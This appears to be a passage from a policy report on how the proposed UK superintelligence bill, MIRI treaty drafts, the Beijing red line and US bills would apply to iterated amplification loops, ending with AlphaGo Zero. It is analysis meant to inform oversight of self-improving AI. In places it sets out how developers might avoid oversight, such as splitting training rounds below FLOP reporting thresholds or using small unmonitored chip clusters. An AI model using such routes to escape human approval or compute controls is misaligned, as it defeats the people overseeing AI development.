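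Complaints about the definitions continued after 2024. At a June 2025 research sprint on ControlAI's policies, Gideon Daniel Giftson T looked for weaknesses in all six of the plan's policies and began by correcting vague definitions, according to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. This is a single hackathon entry and so weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the earlier criticism. As of October 2026, ControlAI does not appear to have published a revised condition, although it has since proposed a separate text, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

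## The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI's bill would make some kinds of AI research by AI systems a crime in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It expressly counts producing training signals as AI research, a question *A Narrow Path* left open. The bill is also narrower than *A Narrow Path*, since its ban on automated research applies only when AI systems act with "material autonomy". Developers can avoid this by having a person specify or approve the important choices in advance. Whether IDA would be legal depends mostly on which choices a person has to approve, and how often.

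### A bill without government support

ControlAI drafted the bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law. Within days, more than 70 MPs and peers had signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

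The government opposes the bill. On the day of Sobel's speech, it said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. A few weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

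In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their work without permission, but the training is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright would also do little to restrain IDA once a developer has a starting model, because the answers used in later training come from the overseer and the models, not from published work.

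The bill is unlikely to become law. As of 25 October 2026, UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. It was twelfth of 28 private members' bills (bills from MPs who are not ministers). MPs rarely get that far down the list in a day, and a single objection can postpone a bill they don't reach. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records MPs calling out "Object" to several bills in a row, each of which moved to a later Friday. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a new parliamentary session is unlikely before late 2027, so Sobel may get further dates, but the bill is unlikely to make much progress without the government's support.

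The known differences between ControlAI's May 2026 draft and the bill Sobel introduced are small. Parliament lists the bill's title without the word "Security". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". Neither change affects IDA, but the second suggests that ControlAI edited the text after May, so other clauses may have changed too. Parallel Parliament explains that a Ten Minute Rule bill may have only a title and a summary at this stage, with the full text to follow.

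The clause numbers and wording below come from ControlAI's May draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. No court has interpreted the draft, and a judge could apply it to IDA differently than this report does.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

The draft defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on what a system can do, while the safety argument for IDA is about what it tries to do. A model that could overpower the police would therefore be illegal under this definition even if it would never try to.

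The draft also restricts three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence:

- Resources are measurable inputs such as computing power. The larger suppliers would have to keep a register of who uses theirs and for what.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence, such as breaking into computer networks or manipulating people into serious harm without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
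- Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. Clause 6 requires the home secretary to name automated AI research and development as one of them.

The bill's provisions on accelerants matter most for IDA. The law would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but nothing would count as an accelerant until the home secretary named it in regulations. The draft requires those regulations but sets no deadline for them, although it gives the home secretary six months to set up schemes for self-reporting and whistle-blowing. A reluctant minister could therefore keep the ban on automated research from taking effect for some time.

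### What clause 6 counts as AI research

Clause 6 lists many kinds of work that count as AI research and development. They include choosing hypotheses and training methods, building and testing models, and running a research project from start to finish. The list also includes designing specialised chips, which *A Narrow Path* would have let AI systems help with.

Two items describe IDA closely. The first is to "acquire, generate or synthesise data or training signals" in order to improve AI systems. In IDA, copies of the current model generate part of almost every training answer, and in a human-modelled loop models generate all of it. The second is to design, implement or modify "feedback, reward or self-correction mechanisms". People usually design the reward model in a project like OpenAI's book trial, but a model that scores the student's answers might count as implementing a reward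 mechanism.

The bill's definition of an AI system includes any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance, which covers every trained model in the loop. The script in OpenAI's puzzle trial would fall outside the definition because its developers had written every rule it followed.

The ban covers the objective of enabling AI systems to do this research "to a substantial extent". That threshold gives IDA little protection, since the helpers are meant to supply a growing share of the teacher's ability. A company could argue that its objective is to build a useful assistant and that having AI do the research is only a means to that end. This argument looks weak, because a company that builds a loop in which models produce the training signals has set out to enable them to do so.

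### The two parts of material autonomy

The remaining condition is the one that could save IDA. An AI system acts with material autonomy only if both of these statements are true:

1. The system "determines or materially influences" the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
2. No person specified or approved those objectives, agenda, designs or methods "in advance of each material stage of direction or design".

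Suppose an AI system suggests a new way of rewarding the student. If an engineer reads and approves the suggestion before anyone uses it, the system has influenced the method but has not acted with material autonomy. If the system switches to the new reward before an engineer approves it, it has acted with material autonomy, even if the engineer approves the change later.

The approval must come from a "natural person", meaning a human being. In a human-modelled loop, the predictor that imitates the overseer therefore cannot give this approval, however accurately it predicts what she would have decided.

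The draft does not require the person to understand what they approve. In a late round of IDA, an overseer might be able to judge a proposed training method only with help from copies of the current model, and her approval would apparently still count. Clause 5, on precursor skills, has a stricter test that Clause 6 lacks. A system can count as acting independently under Clause 5 even when a person is involved, if that person's part is "nominal or perfunctory".

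A court could conclude from this difference that a signature is enough for research. It could also apply the stricter standard to both clauses, because otherwise an engineer could write one sentence on the first day approving everything an AI system might later choose. A court seems more likely to take the stricter view of such blanket approvals, since allowing them would make the approval requirement almost meaningless.

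### The three loops under the bill

In a human-run loop, people choose the tasks and the training method. The helpers' answers influence which subquestion the overseer asks next, but she chooses every subquestion and the final answer before the student trains on it. The helpers' influence probably does not amount to material autonomy. The bill is much more lenient here than *A Narrow Path*, which on its broad reading would forbid the same loop from the second round onward.

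A human-modelled loop is harder to classify. People still choose the tasks and the method, and if only those choices matter, the predictor is just producing training signals in a way that people have approved. But in IDA the overseer's judgments also define what a good answer is. If the predictor makes those judgments for thousands of imaginary towns, the student learns the values that the predictor assigns to things like a bus route to the hospital. A prosecutor could argue that the predictor had materially influenced the training objective and that no person had approved the result.

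An AI-run loop involves material autonomy when AI systems choose the tasks or methods and nobody approves their choices first. The loop would be legal under clause 6 if a person approved those choices beforehand, so the bill does not ban all AI-run loops. It is less clear whether a loop involves material autonomy if the AI system decides only when the next round begins, though timing might be part of the research "agenda".

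Clause 6 sets no minimum model size. The AI agents in PostTrainBench pick the data and methods for training a small model without asking anyone. Running that test in the UK would appear to meet both parts of the definition, although it poses very little danger by itself.

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities that fall within the description of an accelerant. Clause 7 makes it an offence to engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier, and includes work on an accelerant as one example. A loop that breaks clause 14 therefore appears to break clause 7 as well.

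| Version | Material autonomy (clause 6) | Ban on accelerants (clause 14) | Ban on developing superintelligence (clause 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run loop | Probably not | Probably legal | Legal unless it is meant to improve a precursor skill, is otherwise designed to lead to superintelligence, or is reckless |
| Human-modelled loop | Unclear | Illegal if there is material autonomy | Illegal if there is material autonomy, or for the same reasons as a human-run loop |
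| AI-run loop | Yes, unless a person approves the AI's choices in advance | Illegal without that approval | Illegal without that approval, or for the same reasons as a human-run loop |

Even a human-run loop could breach the bill's provisions on precursor skills. In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, a student that trains on thousands of answers about possible attacks will probably also become better at breaking into networks. Clause 7 applies directly if that was the aim, but if it was a side effect, liability depends on whether the developer was reckless. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk once a precursor skill has materially improved, but the prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person would have stopped. A loop that only compares bus plans is much less likely to raise this problem.

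### When a new stage begins

The draft does not define a "material stage". If a company finishes and tests one model before starting the next, each new model is an obvious candidate for a stage. OpenAI's puzzle trial had no such breaks, because the helper changed continually in small steps.

The words "of direction or design" suggest that a stage begins when a person or system makes a choice about where the research is going or how it works. On this reading, the millions of small adjustments inside a training run are not stages. The increases in the size of OpenAI's puzzles were not stages either, because the researchers had fixed the threshold for increasing it in advance. A new stage would have begun if an AI system had looked at the results and switched to a different kind of puzzle.

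A stricter court could treat every round as a stage, because each round gives the overseer a stronger helper. If training is continuous, the court would then have to decide where a round ends. The draft does not settle whether the five levels of the shuffle puzzle required one approval or five, so a lawyer could argue either.

A cautious developer could write down the tasks, methods and thresholds before training and stop whenever the loop was about to depart from the plan. This would slow IDA somewhat, though much less than having a person produce every answer.

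### Whether approving a method approves its signals

The wording of clause 6 favours developers on this point. It requires a person to specify or approve the objectives, agenda, designs and methods, but not the data and training signals, which the same clause lists as a product of AI research. This suggests that ControlAI did not expect anyone to approve each signal, which would be infeasible in a loop that produces millions of them.

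The more a method determines, the more a person approves by approving it. Each question in the shuffle puzzle has only one correct answer, so anyone who approved the halving rule had in effect approved every training answer, apart from the models' mistakes. A method in which a predictor weighs up bus plans determines very little about what makes a bus plan good. If the signals define the objective, someone who has approved only the method has not approved the objective.

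The lenient reading fits the bill's wording better, and English courts have traditionally resolved real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But the strict reading better serves the bill's purpose, because a model that chooses what its successor should value has a great deal of influence over the research.

The lenient reading would also allow methods that have little to do with supervision. Deep Cogito's engineers appear to have chosen their training method in advance, and their models supply the improved answers without any overseer. If human approval of the method is enough, that loop is legal as long as the models don't change the method. In human-modelled IDA, the predictor learns from a person's decisions, and in the original design that person keeps supplying new ones. A developer could therefore say that this person specified the objective through her examples, an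 argument Deep Cogito lacks. For it to succeed, a court would have to accept that a person can specify an objective without writing it down.

### Why a safety purpose may not help

Under clause 7(3), a developer charged with the intentional offence cannot rely on the argument that IDA exists to keep AI under human supervision. It is no defence that the activities were meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that the developer followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a by-product of research with another purpose. Clause 14 has no matching list, but it hardly needs one, because a person with good motives can still do automated AI research intentionally.

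Clause 7(3) does not apply to the reckless offence, and a court deciding whether a developer was reckless must consider any extra precautions the developer took. But clause 8(4)(a) excludes precautions to the extent that they were meant "to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" the development of superintelligence. This exclusion seems to cover IDA, which is supposed to keep a model trustworthy as it becomes more capable and has no built-in point at which the model stops improving. A rule that ended the rounds before the model reached a dangerous level would be a precaution the court could consider, but it would be an addition to IDA.

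The bill's sponsors do not believe that anyone can manage these risks. Sobel told Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons. In a July 2026 article for PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, who thinks the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Irving had earlier worked on scalable oversight with Christiano at OpenAI, so he is familiar with methods like IDA.

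If they are right, it makes sense to give no credit for safety methods that might fail, since a company could otherwise use an unproven method to justify building the system. But researchers also need to find out whether such methods work. They could do much of this testing on models far below superintelligence, and clause 7 allows it if the research is neither designed to lead to superintelligence nor reckless about the risk. Clause 14 is stricter, because it makes automated AI research an offence at any level of capability.

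A safety purpose might still reduce the punishment. When sentencing under clause 17, the court must consider any steps the offender took to prevent, limit or mitigate the risk of developing a superintelligent system. This wording is more generous than that of clause 8(4)(a), but it applies only after a conviction.

### No exemption for research

None of the draft's 42 clauses exempts research or lets a minister or regulator license a project. The home secretary can add accelerants to the list but has no express power to exempt a safe kind of automated research. Clause 31 lets a public authority take over enforcement, but that does not include approving projects in advance.

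Government researchers have no exemption either. The parts of the bill containing these offences bind the Crown, so they would apply to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Inspectors could run and test a company's models, but training a new model by IDA goes beyond running and testing.

A few later clauses soften the bill's effect without permitting anything it bans. The self-reporting scheme in clause 23 is meant to make people less afraid to report accidents if they had taken the required precautions. It might help a team that discovers its AI system has changed the training method without approval. Whistle-blowers who acted in good faith could receive immunity. Regulations on precursor skills would have to be proportionate to the risk, but clause 13 does not extend that requirement to the ban on automated research.

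The location of the work matters more, because under clause 38 the offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK. If a company had its computers in Texas and its overseers in London, a human-run loop might fall under the offences because the overseers do so much of the work, while a human-modelled loop might not, since most of its work would happen in Texas. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban, including limits on accelerants, and to hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year.

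### Penalties and enforcement

An individual who breaks clause 7 could receive any sentence up to life imprisonment. For a company, the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £2 billion could have to pay £200 million, plus about £274,000 for each day that the breach continued. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research under clause 14.

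The court would also have to order the destruction of models, training data and code used to develop a superintelligent system, unless investigators needed them. It is unclear whether this would apply to an IDA project that broke clause 14 but never came close to superintelligence.

Inspectors could enter business premises and demand records, data and access to models if the home secretary had reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. That would let them find out who or what produced the training answers, which is hard to learn by watching a data centre from outside. But the draft does not expressly require developers to record who approved each stage, and without such records it would be hard to prove whether an approval came in time.

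The home secretary could also stop a loop without a conviction. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction requires no suspected offence, so even a human-run loop that followed every rule could have to stop if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of skill. The direction can last six months, and the home secretary can renew it. Ignoring either order could bring up to two years in prison.

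Individuals who take part in a company's offence are liable as if they had committed it themselves. Clause 22 gives them a defence if they prove that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A researcher who designed a human-modelled loop could hardly claim ignorance of what it did. A labeller who spent a few weeks splitting up questions, without being told that a model would learn to imitate her, would have a much better case.

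## Proposals that limit compute, capability or unapproved self-improvement

A rule can restrict IDA without mentioning AI that trains AI. Some proposals limit how much computation goes into a model, how capable it may become, or what it may do without a person's approval. One bill in the US Congress would require some developers to report how much of their AI research they leave to AI systems, but would not forbid anything.

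### MIRI's treaty drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two versions of a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. One is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). No country appears to have adopted either. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing, and MIRI's *Summary* of their paper suggests that the United States and China could start with smaller steps, such as tracking chips.

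Both versions count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a stand-in. They propose three limits:

- Above 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros), developers must report a training run in advance and get approval.
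- Above 10²³ FLOP, the treaty forbids post-training, which means further training of a model that has already been through its main training. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty also counts as post-training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it forbids all training. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the leading edge in August 2025, took about three times as much.

Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* and the paper both define a training run, in the same words, as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play or curriculum training". This covers the distillation step of IDA whether the student learns by imitation or by reward. The definition doesn't mention the teacher, so the limits apply equally to human-run, human-modelled and AI-run loops.

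The two versions differ more in how a developer gets permission:

| | Website version | Paper version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days without a reply, unless the treaty's agency asks for more time | Written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training methods above 10²² FLOP | No approved list | Only methods on an approved list |
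| Exemptions | Two-thirds of the Executive Council must agree | The treaty's technical body grants them, but any member of the Executive Council can veto them |
| Restricted research on training methods | Any improvement that makes frontier models more capable or AI more efficient | Only large steps towards superintelligence or dramatic savings in computation |

Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, a developer could start a medium-sized IDA project if nobody answered its application. In the paper version, either inspector could stop the project, and it could also be stopped if IDA was not on the approved list.

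An exemption could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP or create a presumption of approval below it. Both drafts give safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. IDA is meant to make models safer, but it trains them rather than evaluating them, so it would probably have to qualify as one of the "other activities" that the treaty's director-general considers safe. A developer who exceeded the limits without authorisation could not rely on good intentions, because both drafts would presume that the project was aimed at superintelligence.

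### Ten rounds of a large model

A common estimate of the computation needed for training is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. If a developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of the amplified system's answers, one round takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the reporting limit, but ten rounds take 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is above it.

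Neither version specifies whether to add the rounds together. The strongest evidence for adding them is the phrase "iterative self-play". In self-play, a model improves by repeatedly competing against copies of itself, and the drafters evidently saw the repetition as part of a single process. On this reading, OpenAI's puzzle trial would count as one run, since the student trained continuously while its helpers improved.

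The case for counting the students as separate runs is stronger if a developer finishes each student, tests it, and trains the next one from scratch. The definition refers to "an AI's parameters", and ten students trained this way have ten separate sets of parameters. It also seems unlikely that the drafters wanted to add together the training of every model a company ever makes.

Most developers would probably do something in between and start each student from the previous student's finished parameters, because ten billion tokens are far too few to train a language model of this size from scratch. An inspector would then have good reason to add the rounds together, since otherwise a developer could avoid every limit by stopping and restarting the same training. The paper version would let the treaty's technical body propose a clearer definition, subject to the Executive Council's veto.

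If each round counted separately, a developer could in principle train all ten students in about six weeks without telling anyone, using 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Clusters of up to that size could stay outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations.

### The cost of the teacher's answers

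The teacher also uses computation, and in IDA it can use more than the student. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the helpers use as much computation as the training does once they process three tokens for every token the student trains on.

Suppose that the helpers process 100 billion tokens in a round, ten times as many as the student trains on, which matches the top of the range in the puzzle trial. That takes another 2 × 10²² FLOP and brings the round to 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The legal result then depends on two choices about counting:

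| What an inspector counts | FLOP | Result for a model that has already had its main training |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one round | 6 × 10²¹ | No report or approval |
| Training and helpers' answers in one round | 2.6 × 10²² | Report and approval |
| Training in ten rounds | 6 × 10²² | Report and approval |
| Training and helpers' answers in ten rounds | 2.6 × 10²³ | Forbidden |

The wording favours leaving the helpers out when the student learns by imitation. Answering a subquestion doesn't change any model's parameters, and Scher and colleagues write that their framework focuses on training because controls on the use of models would be more invasive. A developer could produce and store all the answers first, then train on them later.

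The teacher's work is harder to leave out of the compute count when the student is trained with rewards. The drafts list reinforcement learning as a kind of training run, and it requires the student to attempt answers and something to score them. If an amplified system does the scoring, it is arguably part of the process that optimises the student. The same IDA project could therefore use up its compute allowance faster with rewards than with imitation.

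The limit on post-training matters most for IDA, because a developer would usually start with a capable language model. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot take these models back but want to prevent large changes to them. If inspectors add up the compute from every round, the example above would break the post-training limit in its seventeenth round, or in its fourth if they also count the helpers' answers.

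The limits don't distinguish between the three loops, but they would mostly affect human-modelled and AI-run loops. Ten billion tokens make 20 million answers of 500 tokens each. If an overseer spent only two minutes on each answer, a single round would need more than 300 people working full-time for a year. Human-run loops would therefore probably use far less data and stay below 10²² FLOP. A predictor that imitates the overseer removes the need for a person to spend time on each answer.

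### Restricted research

A compute limit becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They are especially worried about inventions that "make much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations", where inference means running a finished model. IDA is meant to do this by using inference to produce better answers and then fine-tuning a student model to give them directly.

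Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research at any scale into improving the methods used to create frontier models, if the improvements increase capabilities or efficiency. Those methods include data generation and training algorithms, but not techniques such as prompting that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. An overseer could therefore keep looking for better ways to split questions among copies of a finished model. But once developers train a student model on the overseer's answers, splitting questions becomes a way of generating data, and research to improve it is restricted if the method is used for frontier models.

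The treaty's agency would classify each restricted research activity as either controlled, meaning it is legal but governments monitor it, or banned, in which case nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper has been public for years, and following it without changes is arguably not research into better methods. A new paper explaining how to make distillation lose less of the teacher's ability could count as such research.

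The paper version is narrower. As quoted in MIRI's summary, it restricts training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the computation required. A small trial on bus plans would probably be legal. But IDA is meant for supervising models on work that people cannot judge, so the version most useful for supervision is also the most likely to be restricted.

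The research rules distinguish between the loops better than the compute limits do. People running a fixed method can use a predictor to produce millions of answers without doing research on methods. An AI that runs a loop to search for better training methods is doing restricted research, even if the models are small.

MIRI's researchers would probably be reluctant to make an exception. Scher and colleagues consider a related plan, using AI to automate safety research. They conclude that it might work if the field were far more cautious than it is today, but that it would be "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. IDA partly answers this objection by leaving the choice of method to people, but it still needs the helpers to be trustworthy in every round.

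### The Beijing red line

A statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, places more weight on human approval than on computation. The group met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

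IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that an AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The next sentence extends this to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* paraphrases this red line as covering AI that improves itself or others. If the red line covers IDA at all, it does so through the extension, because the helpers contribute to a new model rather than changing their own parameters.

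Whether the student has "similar or greater abilities" depends on which system it is compared with. It is meant to be more capable than the previous model, A(n), but if the ceiling condition holds, it is less capable than the amplified system that taught it. In a human-run loop, the amplified system includes a person, so the natural comparison is with A(n). In a human-modelled loop, the predictor and the copies of A(n) form a teacher made entirely of AI, and a developer could claim that this teacher has produced only a weaker system. That argument fails if the student is nearly as capable as the teacher, because "similar" abilities are enough. Good distillation is supposed to produce such a student, since it should lose little capability.

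The line in the Beijing statement also requires both human approval and human assistance, whereas the UK bill's test of "material autonomy" is satisfied if a person approves the AI's choices in advance. An AI-run loop in which an engineer only signs off each round would therefore still cross the Beijing line. The case for a human-modelled loop is stronger because people design the method and supply the examples that the predictor imitates, but the statement doesn't set a minimum amount of assistance.

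The words "be able to" make the rule cover what a system could do, even if it never does it. A model used only to answer subquestions in a carefully supervised, human-run loop could violate the rule if it were able to train a successor alone. Each round of IDA makes this more likely because the models become more capable and nothing in the method prevents them from learning AI research.

IDAIS calls on developers to show convincingly, through thorough tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the red lines. The induction argument for IDA would not currently meet that standard, because it assumes that amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, and nobody has proved either assumption.

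The statement has no legal force. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that senior Chinese officials responded enthusiastically when the scientists presented it. No government appears to have since made this red line law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit AI above a certain level of ability, however developers train it. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September.

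The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed during those weeks. Sanders and Casar's early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also include AI that could disempower humanity.

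The two definitions could set limits one round of IDA apart. In the idealised example with three subquestions, A(1) is as good as one person and A(2) is as good as four. If the models had this ability across most kinds of work, A(1) would be illegal under the earlier definition, but the limit would be A(2) under the later one. Real models don't improve this neatly, and a team of four people isn't necessarily more intelligent than one, so regulators would have to test each student.

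The early summary also covered AI that developers could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Amplification is an easy modification, since it makes a model more capable by connecting copies of it. Under that wording, a regulator could have judged a student model by what a thousand copies can do together. The definition in the later release leaves out the wording about easy modification.

The bill would also restrict some systems well below superintelligence. It would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In the release, Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

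The words "instead of humans" suggest that the main target is the AI-run loop. In a human-run loop, people develop the new AI. A human-modelled loop is again hard to classify, because a predictor replaces the overseer but not the engineers. But Casar, like the Beijing red line, described a capacity rather than an activity, so a helper that could do AI research alone might be illegal in any of the three loops. The sponsors say existing models can automate research to build smarter AI, so a ban on that capacity could affect IDA projects that start with today's leading models.

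The bill's temporary pause would also stop all three loops if they involved sufficiently advanced models. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. A developer could use this process to explain how an IDA project works, but a superintelligent student would still be illegal.

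Violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. The bill was still in committee that autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

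### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have proposed a bill that would measure AI's role in AI research without restricting it. In his office's press release, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides warned about what happens when companies "let machines train machines". The release presents the bill as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

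The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would apply to agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests frontier models before their release. Each agreement would require the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI systems had helped to research or develop the model. NIST could ask for figures the company already keeps, an estimate of the AI work done "without human review", and the method used to make the estimate. The tests would have to check whether the model itself can do AI research autonomously.

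The estimate of unreviewed work would distinguish the loops more clearly than any of the bans would. In a human-run loop, the overseer reads the helpers' answers before she combines them, so the share of unreviewed work could be close to zero. A frontier developer running a human-modelled loop in the same proportions as OpenAI's puzzle trial would have to report that more than 99% of the training answers had no human review.

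The reported percentage might be nearly the same for an AI-run loop, even though its AI systems also choose the methods. To tell the two apart, NIST would need to ask separately who or what chooses the tasks and methods. The bill's wording is broad enough to allow that question, because it covers any use of AI to "facilitate or conduct" research or development.

Companies could also disagree about what counts as review. An overseer might read a random 1% of the predictor's answers and approve the rest as a batch. The book trial raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a reward model scored the attempts during reinforcement learning. The bill doesn't define human review, but NIST could at least see how each company calculated its estimate.

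The disclosure rule covers only developers who agree to have their models tested, and it applies when NIST evaluates a model before release. An IDA project could produce nine helper models that the company never intends to release. NIST could ask how those helpers contributed to the tenth model, but only after the company had used them to build it.

The bill went to the House in August 2026 as H.R. 10180. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists its status as introduced, and there has been no sign of a vote since.

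## AlphaGo Zero: a trained network weaker than its teacher that still improves

A regulator could try to limit IDA by legally requiring the ceiling condition, that no student surpasses its teacher. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017, suggests that this would do little to limit how capable the models eventually become. Its network learned from a stronger teacher throughout training and apparently never caught up. Yet the program started with random moves and, after three days of training, won 100 out of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

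### How search teaches the network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with the rules but no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

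The network could play by itself, by choosing the move it rates most probable. During training, however, it works inside a tree search, which explores possible moves and replies before the program commits to one:

1. The search follows a line of play from the current position. At each point it takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average result so far of the lines that used that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it.
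2. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates who would win from there. The search uses this estimate to update the averages for the moves that led to it.
3. After 1,600 of these lines, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and the network trains on the positions from the game.

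Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 70% and another 30%. The search starts with the first move but finds a strong reply to it, so the first move's average falls. If 1,200 of the 1,600 lines use the second move, training pushes the network's probability for that move towards 75%. The network then favours the better move without any search, and the next search starts from a better guess.

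Training reduces this quantity, apart from a small term that discourages overfitting:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the game's actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's estimate of it. The search's move probabilities are π, the network's are p, and Σ sums over all the moves. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search.

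In the notation used for IDA, the cycle is

A(n+1) = Distill(Search(A(n)))

Search is the amplification step, and training is the distillation step. The best network so far plays against itself in batches of 25,000 games, and newer versions train on those games. Every 1,000 training steps, the latest version plays 400 games against the current best, with both using search, and takes over if it wins more than 55% of them. The researchers set these rules in advance and did not intervene during training.

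### The network without its search

Silver and colleagues trained their largest network for 40 days, on 29 million games. They then rated it with and without search in a tournament against earlier programs, using Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The figure for Crazy Stone, an older Go program, comes from a chart in DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017), *AlphaGo Zero*.

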